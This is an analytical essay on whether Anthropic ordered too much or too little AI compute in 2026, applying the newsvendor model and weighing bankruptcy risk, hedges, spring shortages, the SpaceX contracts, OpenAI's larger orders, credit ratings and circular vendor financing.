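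On 4 June 2026, three days after Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus, Daniela Amodei told the Bloomberg Tech conference that the leading AI companies would need a lot of capital and that the stock market was well suited to supply it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026). A profile accompanying her remarks in CEOInterviews' *Daniela Amodei on AI capital requirements* paraphrases her as saying that Anthropic plans for the best outcome but tries not to commit to more compute than it could productively use.

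Taken literally, that would hardly limit Anthropic. Rao said the company could use a lot of extra compute very quickly, and its researchers always have more experiments to run. The limit that matters is how much compute Anthropic could pay for if revenue disappointed, which is the limit in Dario Amodei's arithmetic.

### The newsvendor model

The newsvendor model is the standard way to analyse this kind of decision in operations research. In the model, a newspaper seller has to buy copies in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. Each copy costs c and sells for r, and the seller can return an unsold copy for s. The seller risks missing sales by buying too few copies or losing money on unsold ones by buying too many.

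Suppose the seller considers one more copy. If a customer turns up for it, the seller gains r − c. If not, the seller loses c − s. Let F be the chance that the copies already ordered will be enough to meet demand. The extra copy is worth buying as long as (1 − F) × (r − c) is greater than F × (c − s). The two sides are equal when

F = (r − c) / (r − s)

and the seller should stop there. If a sale earns much more than an unsold copy loses, F is high and the seller should order for a busy day. If the margin is thin, the seller should order for a quiet one.

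For Anthropic, the copies are units of compute. Per dollar of compute, c is 1 and revenue is an assumed $2.07. If unused capacity is worth nothing, the formula gives 1.07 / 2.07, or about 0.52, so Anthropic should order enough to have about a 52% chance of meeting all demand, which is close to the middle of its forecast. If it could recover half the cost of unused capacity, s would be 0.5 and the answer would rise to about 0.68.

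When s is zero, the formula reduces to the share of revenue left after paying for compute. This is what Amodei meant when he told Patel that margins are "the buffer between buying too much and buying too little". TensorFeed, an AI news site, reported in the spring of 2026 that Anthropic was spending 56 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, down from 71 cents a quarter earlier. That drop raises the formula's result from 0.29 to 0.44, which would have given a company good reason to order more.

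These numbers are only an illustration. The formula should use the revenue from one additional dollar of compute, but $2.07 is an average over all of it, and the two can differ widely. In a simplified example that Amodei gave Patel, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for research and half for serving customers, and earns $150 billion. On average, a dollar of compute earns $1.50, which gives an F of 0.33. But if the company already has enough compute for research and the next dollar goes entirely to serving customers, that dollar earns $3 and F is 0.67. The last customers to arrive may also pay less than the first, which would lower F.

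The illustration leaves out salaries and every other cost besides compute, and including them would lower the order. It also gives spare capacity no value after the year ends, although a data centre that is half empty in 2027 can still serve customers in 2028. Counting that later use would justify a larger order, provided the company is still in business then.

### What the risk of bankruptcy changes

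The newsvendor formula maximises average profit, so it treats a $100 billion loss as exactly cancelling a $100 billion gain. That is reasonable for a newspaper seller, who makes a small bet every day and can recover from a bad one. But Anthropic is making a few very large bets, and one large loss could end the company before the gains arrive.

Suppose the revenue Anthropic could earn in a year with enough compute is equally likely to be anywhere between $250 billion and $1 trillion. Suppose also that each dollar of compute can still bring in $2.07 of revenue, that unused capacity is worthless, and that the company has no savings.

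| Order enough compute for revenue of | Yearly compute bill | Average profit after compute | Chance that revenue fails to cover the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | $121 billion | $129 billion | 0% |
| $518 billion | $250 billion | $220 billion | 0% |
| $638 billion (newsvendor order) | $308 billion | $229 billion | 8% |
| $1 trillion | $483 billion | $142 billion | 31% |

The newsvendor order earns the most on average but leaves an 8% chance that the company can't pay for its compute. Cutting the order to enough compute for $518 billion of revenue removes that risk and lowers average profit by less than $10 billion a year, or about 4%. If the company is worth $1 trillion, an 8% chance of losing it is an expected loss of about $80 billion, so the smaller order is clearly better. The cut lowers F in the formula from 0.52 to 0.36.

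The same reasoning can be written as a formula. Let Q be the order, K the company's cash, and V the value it would lose by failing. The company runs out of money if demand falls below b = [(c − s)Q − K] / (r − s). Each additional unit ordered raises b slightly, so the company has to set the extra risk of losing V against the extra profit. With f(b) as the probability density of demand at that point, the best order satisfies

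F = [(r − c) − V × f(b) × (c − s) / (r − s)] / (r − s)

The new term can only lower F. It is large when the company has a lot to lose and demand could plausibly fall to b. If K is large enough that demand could never fall to b, the term disappears and the ordinary newsvendor rule applies. Limited liability has the opposite effect, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested and may be happy to gamble with their lenders' money. They are most tempted to do this when their shares are nearly worthless, and Anthropic's shares are not.

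This also gives Amodei a better answer to Patel than the one about slow adoption. He told Patel he found it hard to imagine AI revenue staying below trillions of dollars until 2030. In the slow scenario he could imagine, revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions in 2028 and the trillions two years later. Someone who believes that should assign a very large V to surviving 2028. Expecting powerful AI soon is therefore a reason both to want more compute and to take less risk of bankruptcy.

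However, the table does not support very small orders. Ordering for the bottom of the range gives up $100 billion of average profit compared with the newsvendor order, and makes the company no safer than the $518 billion order does. The model also treats V as fixed, but if a company that orders too little falls behind its competitors, its value falls and the best order is higher than the formula gives.

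### Whether a hedge exists

A hedge pays out, or saves money, when a bet goes wrong. Amodei is right that none exists for the order he described. If a company owed $1 trillion a year and earned $250 billion, it would be $750 billion short in the first year alone, which is more than any insurer could cover. The company could bet against chipmakers' shares, which would probably fall if demand for AI collapsed. But it would struggle to place a large enough bet, and the bet would pay nothing if customers had moved to another AI company instead.

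Anthropic can partly hedge the smaller orders it has actually placed in several ways. The simplest is to sign contracts it can leave. Rao said Anthropic builds flexibility into its deals, and the clearest example is the SpaceX contract, which requires 90 days' notice to end. If Anthropic found at the start of a year that it didn't need some of this capacity, it would pay for three months and save the other nine, which is like recovering 75% of the cost. With s at 0.75, the newsvendor formula gives 0.81, so it makes sense to order far more under such a contract than under one with fixed payments. But SpaceX has the same right to leave, and could use it in a boom, when Anthropic would most want to keep the chips.

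The analyst Nick Patience wrote on the first day of trading that Anthropic may now also end its $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which missed the deadline to secure its lease. Ending it could save money if demand turns out to be low, but only by luck, since the right to leave depends on Lambda's problems, not Anthropic's revenue.

Another hedge is to order too little at first and buy the rest at short notice. The $5.0 billion of short-term compute that Anthropic bought in the third quarter of 2026 shows what this costs. Rijo links the purchase to a swing from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. That probably overstates its effect because, according to Sacra, the third quarter also included about $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, more than the whole loss. Without those charges and share-based pay, the operating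 margin fell from 19% to 15%. Late buying seems to have reduced Anthropic's profits without endangering the company.

Buying compute at short notice may not work so well for larger gaps. Rao said that as Anthropic's total capacity grows, the compute it can get this way becomes a smaller share of the total. A company that needs a few hundred megawatts can look for someone with spare chips, but there may be nobody with five spare gigawatts, particularly when every AI company is short at once.

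Customers could take on some of the risk by promising to pay in advance. Rao mentioned signing two commitments worth tens of millions of dollars each during a 20-minute car ride. At $50 million each, Anthropic would need about 1,400 such commitments to cover the $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic could also use spare chips for research, but it could still lose money. In Amodei's simplified example, if customers brought in only $90 billion instead of $150 billion, researchers would get $70 billion of the $100 billion of compute and could train a stronger model, but the company would lose $10 billion that year. How much Anthropic could recover by subletting unused capacity depends on the terms of each contract and on who else wants the capacity.

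The last hedge, cash, is the most useful because it helps whatever the cause of the shortfall. Rao said in May that Anthropic had raised $75 billion since he joined, with another $50 billion to come, and that it did so "more because of that cone of uncertainty" than to cover losses. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by the time of the prospectus the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The share sale added at least $68 billion, and Patience puts it at $81.3 billion, so Anthropic has roughly $200 billion to fall back on.

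In the example above, $200 billion of cash would remove the first-year risk from the newsvendor order and cut the risk of the $1 trillion order from 31% to about 4%. It is also almost three times the actual $70.7 billion bill for the year after September 2026. It would help much less over several bad years, because it covers less than half of what falls due before the end of 2030 and little more than a fifth of the full $900.9 billion.

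## The case that buying too little costs more

Dwarkesh Patel thought Amodei's caution did not fit his forecast. Ordering slowly "seems rational if you have more moderate timelines", he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, but Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. When Amodei answered that customers would take time to adopt such systems, Patel replied that the geniuses could start their own companies or work on AI research without waiting for customers such as JPMorgan or a drug company. Human wages come to about $50 trillion a year, and Patel said he would "happily buy $5 trillion worth of compute" to run real geniuses.

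This only partly answers Amodei. A company founded by AI systems would still need to find customers and get regulators' approval while paying for compute every month. AI research is a better example, because an AI company could use the systems on its next model immediately. But that work brings in no revenue until the model is on sale. Patel ended by saying that Amodei's plans would also suit someone who thought trillions of dollars of revenue were ten years away, but Amodei rejected this claim.

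Another argument for buying more computing power is based on what happens to any AI company that runs short, and it does not depend on geniuses.

### What a shortage costs

A company that has ordered too little computing power can't quickly correct the mistake. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies the supply of AI chips, explained why in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, expands carefully because it could go bankrupt if it built factories without enough orders to fill them. Makers of memory chips and gas turbines have the same problem. These suppliers therefore face a version of Amodei's dilemma, and a shortage of computing power can last until all of them have expanded.

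Compute gets more expensive as supply runs short. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report from April 2026, gives a market price of $4.08 for an hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, up 48% in two months. CoreWeave had raised its prices by more than 20% and wanted smaller customers to sign for three years instead of one. A late buyer can therefore have to pay more and commit for longer. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis also warned that Anthropic might have to settle for lower-quality compute because OpenAI was locking up the best supply, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*.

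Customers who can't get service may leave for good. The newsvendor formula in the previous section counts a missed sale only once, but a customer who moves to a competitor also takes away future sales. If each unit of unserved demand costs the company a further g in later profit, the formula becomes

F = (r − c + g) / (r − s + g)

F rises from 0.52 with the earlier figures to 0.68 if a lost customer would have brought in one more year of the same profit, and to 0.76 for two more years. In the earlier example, where revenue could be anywhere from $250 billion to $1 trillion, counting one more year of lost profit raises the best order from enough compute to support $638 billion of revenue to enough for about $761 billion.

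The larger order also doubles the chance that revenue fails to cover the compute bill, from 8% to 16%. But a company with $200 billion of cash could pay the first year's bill even at the bottom of the range. Anthropic has had roughly that much since its share sale, far more than when Amodei spoke in February, so the case for a larger order is stronger now.

A shortage can also slow research, which is easy to miss because profits rise at the same time. In Amodei's simplified example, a company plans to split $100 billion of compute evenly between research and customers. If customers want $225 billion worth of service instead of $150 billion, serving them takes $75 billion of the compute. Profit then rises from $50 billion to $125 billion, but research gets half of the compute the company planned. Amodei told Patel that a company that underestimates demand might "be very profitable but have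 no compute for research".

Buying too little compute would lead to a weaker model later. If returns to compute are logarithmic, as Amodei argues, halving research compute loses only as much progress as the last doubling gained. Patel objected that a company without the best model would soon lose its profit margin, so even a small gap could be expensive if competitors are close.

### The shortages of spring 2026

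Anthropic's customers started to notice the shortage of computing power in the first months of 2026, while its annualised revenue was more than tripling. In late March some heavy users reported using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American. Anthropic told subscribers that their allowances would run down faster at peak times (8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*). It also stopped some outside tools, including OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI responded by announcing that it would double its own limits, Axios reported.

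The service also kept failing. Claude's API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model, worked 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, according to The Decoder. It was down for nearly 23 hours in total. Established cloud providers usually achieve 99.99%, which would mean about 13 minutes of outages over the same period. David Hsu, who founded the software company Retool, told the Journal that he preferred Anthropic's model but had moved to OpenAI because of the outages.

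Ookla, a firm that measures internet services, found the same pattern in user complaints to the website Downdetector. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that four leading AI apps had a combined 51 days of serious disruption in the first quarter. Claude had 39, Google's Gemini seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two. However, Ookla counted a day as serious when complaints exceeded ten times the service's own median. This probably exaggerates Claude's problems relative to ChatGPT's, because very few Claude users complained in early 2025, which kept its median low.

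Anthropic disputed that a lack of compute caused all of its problems. Many developers complained that Claude Code had become careless, and *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) links the complaints to a change in early March that reduced how much work the model did on each request by default. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said Anthropic made the change because users thought the tool was consuming too many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. A spokesperson said Anthropic does not degrade its models to cope with demand. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 April the company was blaming engineering mistakes for the decline.

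Those explanations may account for the worse answers, but not for the peak-hour limits, because a company with spare chips has no reason to push its customers to work in the evening.

Some of the demand would have been hard to foresee. According to Nolan, many people switched to Claude after the Trump administration designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" during a dispute over military use of its models. To have chips ready for those users, Anthropic would have had to order them a year or more before the dispute.

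The shortages also led some observers to wonder whether Anthropic had enough chips to release Mythos widely. The model, announced in April, was more capable than Anthropic's earlier models but also larger and more expensive to run, and only a select group of large firms could use it. Anthropic said it was limiting access because Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and in May Amodei denied that a lack of compute was the reason. His denial is plausible, because a company short only of chips could have sold access to anyone willing to pay a very high price. Choosing customers by who they are makes more sense as a security measure. Still, a general release would have strained Anthropic's capacity.

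It is much harder to say how much business Anthropic lost. Tech Brew reports that some business customers left because of the outages, but these accounts name only Retool. Anthropic's revenue grew faster in those months than almost anyone had expected, though the shortage may have prevented even faster growth.

It had not ended by the autumn. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini, according to Patience. The survey counted ordinary plan allowances as well as capacity limits, so some of these companies may simply have needed a more expensive plan. But that applies to all three products, and Claude's figure is much higher.

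### Whether the SpaceX contracts were an expensive correction

On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Amodei told developers the same day that the company had planned for tenfold growth in 2026 but was growing at a pace that could make it 80 times as big, according to a New York Times report that Parekh quotes. He said Anthropic was "working as quickly as possible" to provide more compute. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reported that the deal let Anthropic raise the limits on Claude Code and the API. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reported that Anthropic added capacity in a second data centre, Colossus 2, two weeks later.

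Anthropic signed these contracts in a hurry to fill a gap, so they were clearly a correction. Whether it overpaid depends on how many chips it got for its money. Harmon (2026) calculates a price of $7.78 per chip per hour, about double what Amazon charged for Nvidia's older H100 chips without a long contract. But he divides the original fee of $1.25 billion a month by the chips in Colossus 1 alone, although the fee also covered capacity in Colossus 2. At the April market price of $4.08 per hour for a Blackwell chip, the fee would have rented about 420,000 chips. If Colossus 2 supplied 200,000 of those, Anthropic paid roughly the market price, which was high because of the shortage.

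Anthropic's fee alone would have covered the costs of SpaceX's AI computing business in the first quarter of 2026. The business lost about $2.5 billion that quarter on revenue of about $800 million, which implies costs of about $3.3 billion, or $1.1 billion a month. ActuIA, a French AI news site, cites the same figures to argue that the price was too low to cover SpaceX's costs. Those costs have presumably risen since then as Colossus 2 has grown, so the fee may not have covered them for long.

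22V Research (2026) puts the price of Anthropic's recent, longer contracts with Nscale and Lambda at about $16 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, the roughly $37 billion a year that Anthropic will pay SpaceX at full delivery would buy about 2.3 GW. If SpaceX delivers less than that, Anthropic is paying extra to have the chips early.

Anthropic's own accounts give the best evidence that buying late was expensive. Its amended prospectus, which Cape Fear Advisors quotes, describes the $5.0 billion of short-term compute it bought in the third quarter as costing "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. At the second quarter's rate, its third-quarter compute bill would have been about $1.7 billion lower. That is a rough estimate of the cost of buying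 late. Engineers were also making the chips more efficient, which hid some of the increase, and some of the new capacity may not have been in full use.

A premium of $1.7 billion would be about 10% of the quarter's revenue. Anthropic still earned $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute, so buying late was probably much better than turning customers away. Ordering the same capacity earlier at the lower price would have been better still.

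The right to cancel on 90 days' notice makes the SpaceX contracts less risky for Anthropic, but getting that right may have been luck, because in a shortage the seller decides how much flexibility the buyer gets. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote on X in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's".

### OpenAI's larger and earlier orders

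OpenAI made the opposite choice. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, though not all of them were binding. Anthropic's purchase commitments and future leases totaled about $105 billion at the end of 2025.

In April 2026 OpenAI told investors that "rapidly and consistently" adding capacity had given it a key advantage over Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). Tiny Core Studios' *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has a Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at 1.9 GW and Anthropic's at 1.4 GW. For 2027 OpenAI expected to have more than 10 GW, compared with 7 or 8 GW for Anthropic. Nolan reports that OpenAI's revenue chief also called Anthropic's failure to secure enough compute a "strategic misstep" in an internal memo. According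 to The Decoder, she wrote that the effects were already visible in Anthropic's products.

OpenAI had obvious reasons to say this to investors and staff while a competitor was overtaking it. Its forecast for Anthropic also soon went out of date, because Anthropic signed most of its large contracts from April onwards. But the outages and usage limits suggest that OpenAI was right about the spring.

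OpenAI ordered more but still ran short. It closed Sora, its video app, partly to free chips for coding and business products. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, told the Journal that she spent much of her time looking for compute OpenAI could use soon, and that the company was shelving projects because it didn't have enough. Either OpenAI had also ordered too little, or demand was growing too fast for any affordable order to meet it.

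By the third quarter of 2026 the two companies' results looked very different.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Adjusted result as a share of revenue | −109% | 15% |

OpenAI's loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). But *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that the loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. OpenAI's adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, which would bring the loss to $13.5 billion. Anthropic's adjusted figure also leaves out pay in shares, along with the donation charges that contributed to its reported loss.

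Buying too much compute explains at most part of the difference. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, most without paying, and serving them would cost OpenAI money even if it had forecast demand perfectly. OpenAI has not published how much of its capacity, if any, stood idle. Nolan notes that the two companies count some sales differently, so their revenue figures aren't fully comparable. OpenAI also already had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

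The quarter also doesn't show that OpenAI's early buying failed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery to new models, AI agents and aggressive price cuts. Lower prices and higher usage limits both increase use, and a company needs chips to serve it. So some of OpenAI's early orders may be paying off now, and capacity that loses money in 2026 could still help it win customers in 2027.

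The comparison counts against the stronger claim that running short of compute is fatal. Anthropic entered the year with less compute than OpenAI, had worse outages and bought chips late at high prices. It still earned more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter and made an adjusted profit.

### Anthropic's reply

Amodei answers that a company can survive a shortage of computing power but not insolvency. Tech Brew paraphrases him as saying that losing customers in the short term is better than bankrupting the company by overestimating demand. Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports his claim that a company can survive a shortage.

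Buying too much usually leads to losses first, and a company becomes insolvent only when nobody will cover them. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion in a quarter and was still raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times. But investors might stop covering losses just as customers stop buying, since both would be reacting to the same disappointment with AI. Amodei's reply is therefore a very strong argument against ordering $1 trillion of computing power a year, but a weaker one against ordering, say, a third more than Anthropic did.

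Even a moderately larger order looked riskier in 2025 than it does in hindsight. The short-term compute Anthropic bought in the third quarter of 2026 cost $5.0 billion, or $20 billion at a yearly rate. If it could have bought the same capacity for a third less by ordering a year or more ahead, it would have had to commit to about $13 billion a year, on top of its other orders, when its annualised revenue was still below $10 billion. If growth had then stopped, that order alone would have cost more than all of its revenue.

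Anthropic can afford to take more risk now, and it has. It signed most of its current commitments after the shortages began, which suggests that it accepted much of the case for buying more. Mowshowitz, who put the total at roughly $800 billion in October, thought that "they will need more."

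## The case that the commitments are already too large

At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic planned its capacity around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, according to EconoTimes. If the forecasts are sound, revenue should exceed the level in that scenario about nine times out of ten. At the end of December, Anthropic had promised to pay about $105 billion for future capacity. By mid-November 2026 it had promised $900.9 billion, and critics no longer believe it is buying cautiously. Prior argues that the third-quarter results "effectively forced" Amodei "to abandon" his case for discipline.

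Relative to revenue, Anthropic's commitments are about as large as they were when Amodei spoke. The $105 billion was nearly 12 times annualised revenue at the time, and $900.9 billion is about 11 times the $80 billion that Sacra reported for October 2026. But the same multiple is riskier when growth is slower. Revenue that grows tenfold a year reaches 11 times its starting level in about a year, while revenue that doubles each year takes about three and a half years. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it expects its growth rate to decline.

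### What lenders and credit analysts expect

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P and Fitch class ratings of BBB− and above as investment grade, and BB+ and below as speculative, or "junk". Many insurers and pension funds can hold little or no junk debt, so a company rated just below investment grade has fewer possible lenders and pays more interest.

In June the Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade. KBRA had little data, according to 许's *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, a Chinese account of a Financial Times report. Anthropic supplied its revenue, its adjusted operating income and a forecast for the second quarter, but not its free cash flow. KBRA's analysts estimated some of the missing data and scored the company's risks instead of building a full financial model.

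The rating covered about $4.4 billion of junior debt, which is repaid last, in a $35 billion chip financing. Broadcom guaranteed the rest, which was senior debt. The junior debt yielded about 8.5% and the senior debt 5.75%, so lenders wanted about 2.75 percentage points more to rely on Anthropic instead of Broadcom. That extra yield would cover losses of about 2.5% of the junior debt a year. In October Anthropic was offering Blackstone more than 10% on its next chip deal, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Offers Blackstone Over 10% Yield on a Junk-Rated Chip Deal* (2026). If guaranteed debt still paid 5.75%, the extra yield on that deal would cover losses of almost 4% a year. Lenders probably expect smaller losses than these, because part of the extra yield pays them for tying up their money.

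Blackstone had told its partners for months to expect an investment-grade rating by the end of the year. It then changed its guidance to the BB range or above, according to 凤凰网's *黑色星期五”的导火索* (2026), another Chinese account of the Financial Times' reporting. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) reports that managers of large bond funds also expected a BB rating in late November. The three main rating agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, had not yet published ratings.

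About half of the $900 billion Anthropic has committed to spend falls due after 2030, and some of the alarm comes from misreading that schedule. According to Radar Digital, Craig Manchuck, a fund manager at Osterweis Capital Management, asked how anyone could price a company that must spend that much within two years.

A low rating such as BB makes large commitments more expensive to finance. The October deal was to include $18 billion of junior debt, so an extra 1.5 percentage points of interest would add $270 million a year. But a BB rating would not show that Anthropic had bought too much, because a five-year-old company with one line of business might get the same rating with much smaller orders. Kevin Paffrath, who runs a YouTube channel on finance, points out that SpaceX has investment-grade ratings from all three agencies, and suggests that its rockets and Starlink satellites are the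 reason.

### Payments that are mostly fixed

Critics argue that Anthropic can't easily reduce its payments for computing power, while its customers can leave, the price of AI work tends to fall, and chips lose value before Anthropic has finished paying for them. inter.capital describes this as a race between revenue from tokens and "a contractually fixed compute bill".

Not all of the bill is fixed. Radar Digital puts $186.2 billion of the $900.9 billion in contracts that carry conditions or termination rights. The comparable figure in the amendment of 2 November was $213.8 billion, so the firm part of the total apparently rose by about $33 billion in eight days, to $715 billion. (Prior's figure of $415 billion of conditional payments is much higher, perhaps because he includes any capacity that Anthropic pays for only on delivery.)

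Paffrath calculated that Anthropic would need about 17 years of profit to cover its commitments. He subtracted $231 billion of cash and expected share-sale proceeds from about $800 billion of commitments, then divided the remaining $569 billion by a possible profit of $32 billion a year. This method counts the cost of compute twice, because profit is what remains after a company has paid for compute. A better comparison would use revenue and account for when the payments are due.

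| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

The commitments are hardest to meet from 2028 to 2030, when Anthropic would pay $117 billion a year. To keep compute at 48 to 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, as in the second and third quarters of 2026, it would need annual revenue of roughly $200 billion to $245 billion, about three times the October level. Kahn reports that Anthropic says in the prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

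Anthropic could probably survive until 2031 without that growth, though, because it has raised so much money. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit in September. The public share sale added about $79 billion and a private sale another $26 billion, for a total of about $250 billion. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's $17.0 billion for the next 17 quarters, Anthropic would take in another $289 billion, bringing the total to about $540 billion. Its commitments come to $451.6 billion, and its other costs would add about $78 billion if they also stayed level, for a total of about $530 billion.

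This leaves out taxes, interest and pay in shares, and there is almost no room for error. If revenue fell by a third and stayed there, Anthropic would be about $85 billion short before the end of 2030. Still, Anthropic could meet its commitments and survive the decade without rapid growth, but its shareholders would get no return on their money.

### Customers who are free to leave

Kahn reports that about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use. Many of them can cut their use or end their contracts with little or no notice. In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations (sales under contract that it had not yet delivered), which is less than three months' revenue. Even the timing of this revenue is uncertain, because it depends on how much customers use Claude, according to EconoTimes'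 *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026).

Meta halved the number of its staff using Claude and Microsoft cut its Claude budget by a third, according to an October headline on Wallstreetcn, the site that published 许's article. Both companies build competing models, so they have more reason to cut back than most customers.

Many businesses take on fixed costs without contracted customers. A supermarket can reasonably sign a long lease, even though its shoppers are free to go elsewhere, because most of them come back and it can estimate how many. Anthropic has less history to go on, but its customers have stayed through some bad periods. Mowshowitz thinks the practical quality of its models slipped relative to competitors' in the third quarter. Revenue still rose 47% that quarter, despite the usage limits. Customers' freedom to leave hasn't yet hurt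 Anthropic much, although its competitors were also short of chips at the time.

Anthropic is also trying to close the gap by moving business customers to multi-year, minimum-spend contracts that they can't cancel. In return, customers get cheaper tokens, so Anthropic gives up some revenue now to make later revenue more certain.

### Falling prices

Competing AI companies can win customers by charging less for the same work. OpenAI cut prices aggressively in the third quarter, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may have to reduce token prices too.

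Price cuts hurt profits most when costs are fixed. If Anthropic had charged 42% less in the third quarter and customers had used no more, its compute costs would have equaled its revenue.

A much smaller price cut would still hurt investors. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) concluded that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service) of 40% to 50% to justify the $965 billion at which investors valued it before the share sale. It estimated that the company would be worth 70% to 81% less if the margin were below 35%. PitchBook seems to count research compute as a cost of service, because its 44% margin estimate for the second quarter matches the 56 cents of compute per dollar of revenue that TensorFeed reported at the time. On that basis, the third-quarter margin was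 42%, and an 11% price cut with no increase in use would have taken it below 35%.

The reply is that costs have fallen even faster than prices. Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers rose 135% in the year to the first half of 2026, to $2.4 billion, while revenue rose about 1,300%. This implies that the cost per dollar of revenue fell from about 88 cents to 15 cents. Anthropic could therefore cut prices a lot before losing money on an additional customer. Lower prices also encourage use, and if halving the price more than doubles use, revenue rises.

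Long contracts weaken this reply. If engineers find a way to do the same work on half the chips, a company that rents by the month can return the other half, but Anthropic has to keep paying for them and find them new work. Greater efficiency is very valuable to Anthropic while customers are waiting for capacity, but when none are waiting, it mainly leaves more chips idle.

### Ageing chips

Newer chips usually do more work for each dollar and each unit of electricity, which lowers the market rent for older ones. Anthropic's rent under a fixed lease doesn't fall with it. Suppose new chips do 30% more work per dollar each year. In the fifth year of a lease, a competitor renting the latest chips would pay 35 cents for work that costs Anthropic a dollar. The competitor could then charge prices that Anthropic couldn't match without losing money.

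The Broadcom leases are the most exposed, with $125.2 billion of rent over five-year terms. The cloud contracts may be less exposed, even though Amazon's runs to 2036, because their minimums are amounts of money. Amazon will probably introduce several generations of Trainium before then, and if the terms let Anthropic spend later payments on newer chips, it won't be paying for 2026 technology in 2035. Under Anthropic Direct, it can also commit to a building before choosing the chips.

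In the spring of 2026, however, chip rents rose sharply, so a company that had signed a long lease at 2025 prices would have been paying well below the market rate. But rents rose because of a chip shortage, and a fall in demand would end that shortage. Anthropic would then be paying above-market rent just as its revenue disappointed, and other companies trying to sublet their spare chips would push rents down further.

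### Circular finance

Anthropic spends much of its money with suppliers that also invest in it. Google and Amazon may still invest up to $35 billion between them, and Forlini lists another $42 billion of potential financing from Broadcom. According to 许, the Broadcom financing may work by Anthropic paying its chip rent with notes that convert into shares. Together these amounts come to $77 billion, about 9% of Anthropic's commitments.

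Alongside the public share sale, investors including Google and Nvidia agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the offer price. Nvidia makes the chips that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, so some of Nvidia's money may come back to it indirectly.

Critics object that such deals can make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although it has in effect swapped chips for shares. If customers then pay to use those chips, the AI company can buy the next batch with that revenue, and the investment has only helped it start sooner. If they don't, it needs another investment to buy the next batch, and the chipmaker's sales keep rising until it stops investing. In the late 1990s the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent telephone companies money to buy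 their products, and lost heavily when those customers failed.

Amodei defended modest vendor financing in December 2025. He argued that a fast-growing company needs a data centre before it has earned the money to pay for one, and that a supplier with plenty of cash can cover part of the cost and recover it as revenue arrives. That works as long as customers outside the financing arrangement pay for what the data centre produces.

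So far, the deals have mostly financed real demand. Businesses that pay by use supplied most of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for those six months at a positive $3.9 billion. Customers ran into usage limits, and Anthropic paid extra for more chips, which a company with idle capacity would not do. But most of the commitments are for capacity that will arrive from 2027 onwards, and we can't tell from the present shortage whether customers will want it.

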